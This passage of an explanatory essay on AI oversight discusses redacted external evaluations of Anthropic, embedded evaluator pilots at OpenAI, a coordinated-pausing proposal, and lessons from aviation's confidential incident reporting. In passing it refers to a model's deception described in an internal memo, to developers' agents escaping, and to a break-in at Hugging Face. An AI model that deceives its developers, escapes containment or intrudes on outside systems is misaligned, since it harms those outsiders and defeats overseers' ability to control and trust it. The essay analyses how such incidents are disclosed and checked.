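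The redactions hid Anthropic's methods much better than its speed. Most of the METR team judged that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubled speed in its first sentence. A competitor could learn from it that Anthropic was pulling away, and might speed up in response. A legislator could read the same figure but could not check it. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had relied on and to say where a redaction mattered, but Brinsa quotes its admission that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

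That trust depends on METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. METR disclosed the ties itself, and its November findings did not flatter Anthropic, but it still has access only at Anthropic's discretion.

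OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in December, to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and can report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models behaved like the model in the memo, Transluce could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which receives the full report, but not the public.

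Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how its work was limited. Under other terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

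Sam Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. Apollo has already used its right to complain. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that it might not reach a firm conclusion. The right to describe such limits at least stops a company from presenting a restricted inspection as a full one that found no problems.

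An evaluator that works with several companies could also hide which of them is ahead. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote one public report. If such a report described the worst behaviour found at any company without naming the company, the public would get a warning and rivals would learn less about where they stood relative to each other. But each company could still compare the findings with its own private report, and with so few companies it might guess whose model was involved.

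### Telling rivals to stop

A warning sent to competitors will speed them up unless they have a reason to pause as well. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, tried to supply one. They proposed their scheme, whose antitrust risks Lawfare discussed, in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at developing biological weapons.
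2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers are told about the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume when their models meet safety thresholds.

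The ban on publishing related research is meant to keep others from quickly building a model with the same dangerous skill. But Alaga and Schuett don't settle how to define a similar model, which is a problem for the third step. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. A rival would need these details about the failed model to decide which of its own models to pause, but they are method information.

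One of their options, which might solve this, is for a single auditor to test every developer's models and notify the others when one fails. The auditor would already know how each model was built, so it could tell a rival which training run to stop without explaining why that run was similar to the failed model's. The rival would still learn that someone had reached a dangerous level of capability, but it could not use the news to catch up while its own run was on hold.

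Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, sign up with a common auditor, or pause because the law requires it. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the experts did not have to say what counts as sufficiently dangerous, and Alaga and Schuett don't set a threshold either.

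The scheme would have helped in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused without any public sign that Anthropic was pausing too. But it would have done nothing about developers who had not joined, and a company can't restrict access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The leading company might also avoid difficult tests, since failing one would stop its most valuable project while trailing companies with dissimilar models continued.

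### Aviation's confidential reports

Critics fear that confidential channels bury bad news. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had an internal reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard the warning.

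In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked pilots and controllers to report their mistakes. Few trusted the programme, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. NASA anonymises the reports, uses them to warn the FAA and the industry about hazards, and publishes them. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected.

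Aviation workers now file around 100,000 reports a year. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to know how much the reports contributed. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and these have probably saved many lives.

Denmark offers better evidence that fear of punishment keeps people silent. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk penalties for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 the country made reporting confidential and mostly free of punishment. Denmark's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The number of such incidents probably hadn't tripled, so most had presumably gone unreported before the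 change. These figures don't show whether flying became safer.

AI companies could copy part of this. A neutral body could collect near misses from every developer and circulate the lessons, so that companies could avoid flaws already found in another's test environment. But anonymity works in aviation because there are thousands of flights a day. With only a few frontier developers, a report that "a developer's agents escaped in July" would not stay anonymous for long. A report of an escape may also show rival companies what a developer's agents can do, whereas an airline gains nothing from learning that a rival's pilot misread a chart.

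Aviation keeps some safety reports confidential, but when an aircraft crashes, government investigators publish what they find, even when it embarrasses those involved. An equivalent rule for AI might keep near misses confidential but make incidents public once they harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The deception in the memo would then stay confidential, although it might be a more serious warning than the break-in.

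### When honesty costs too much

The opposite worry is that honest companies are punished for public disclosure and others learn to keep quiet. The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic might have this effect.

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $100 million in fines, lawsuits and lost sales, while being caught hiding it would cost $400 million. If the company cares only about money, it will disclose when it thinks the chance of being caught is above 25%. A regulator could lower that threshold to 12.5% by either halving the cost of disclosure or doubling the cost of being caught. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators also encourage disclosure by raising the chance of being caught.

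OpenAI's quick disclosure in July is therefore weak evidence that companies will be honest, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and the chance of being caught was close to 100%. An incident inside a company's own network, like the deception in the memo, is a much harder test of honesty. Disclosure then depends mostly on whether employees feel safe reporting the incident and whether an outsider is on site.

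Leniency also has to be limited. If a company could escape all liability by reporting an accident, it would have less reason to prevent one. The FAA's approach avoids this by forgiving honest mistakes but not deliberate violations. Even then, a company can only report what it finds, and one that fears the consequences may stop looking. A reporting rule therefore works better alongside a duty to test.
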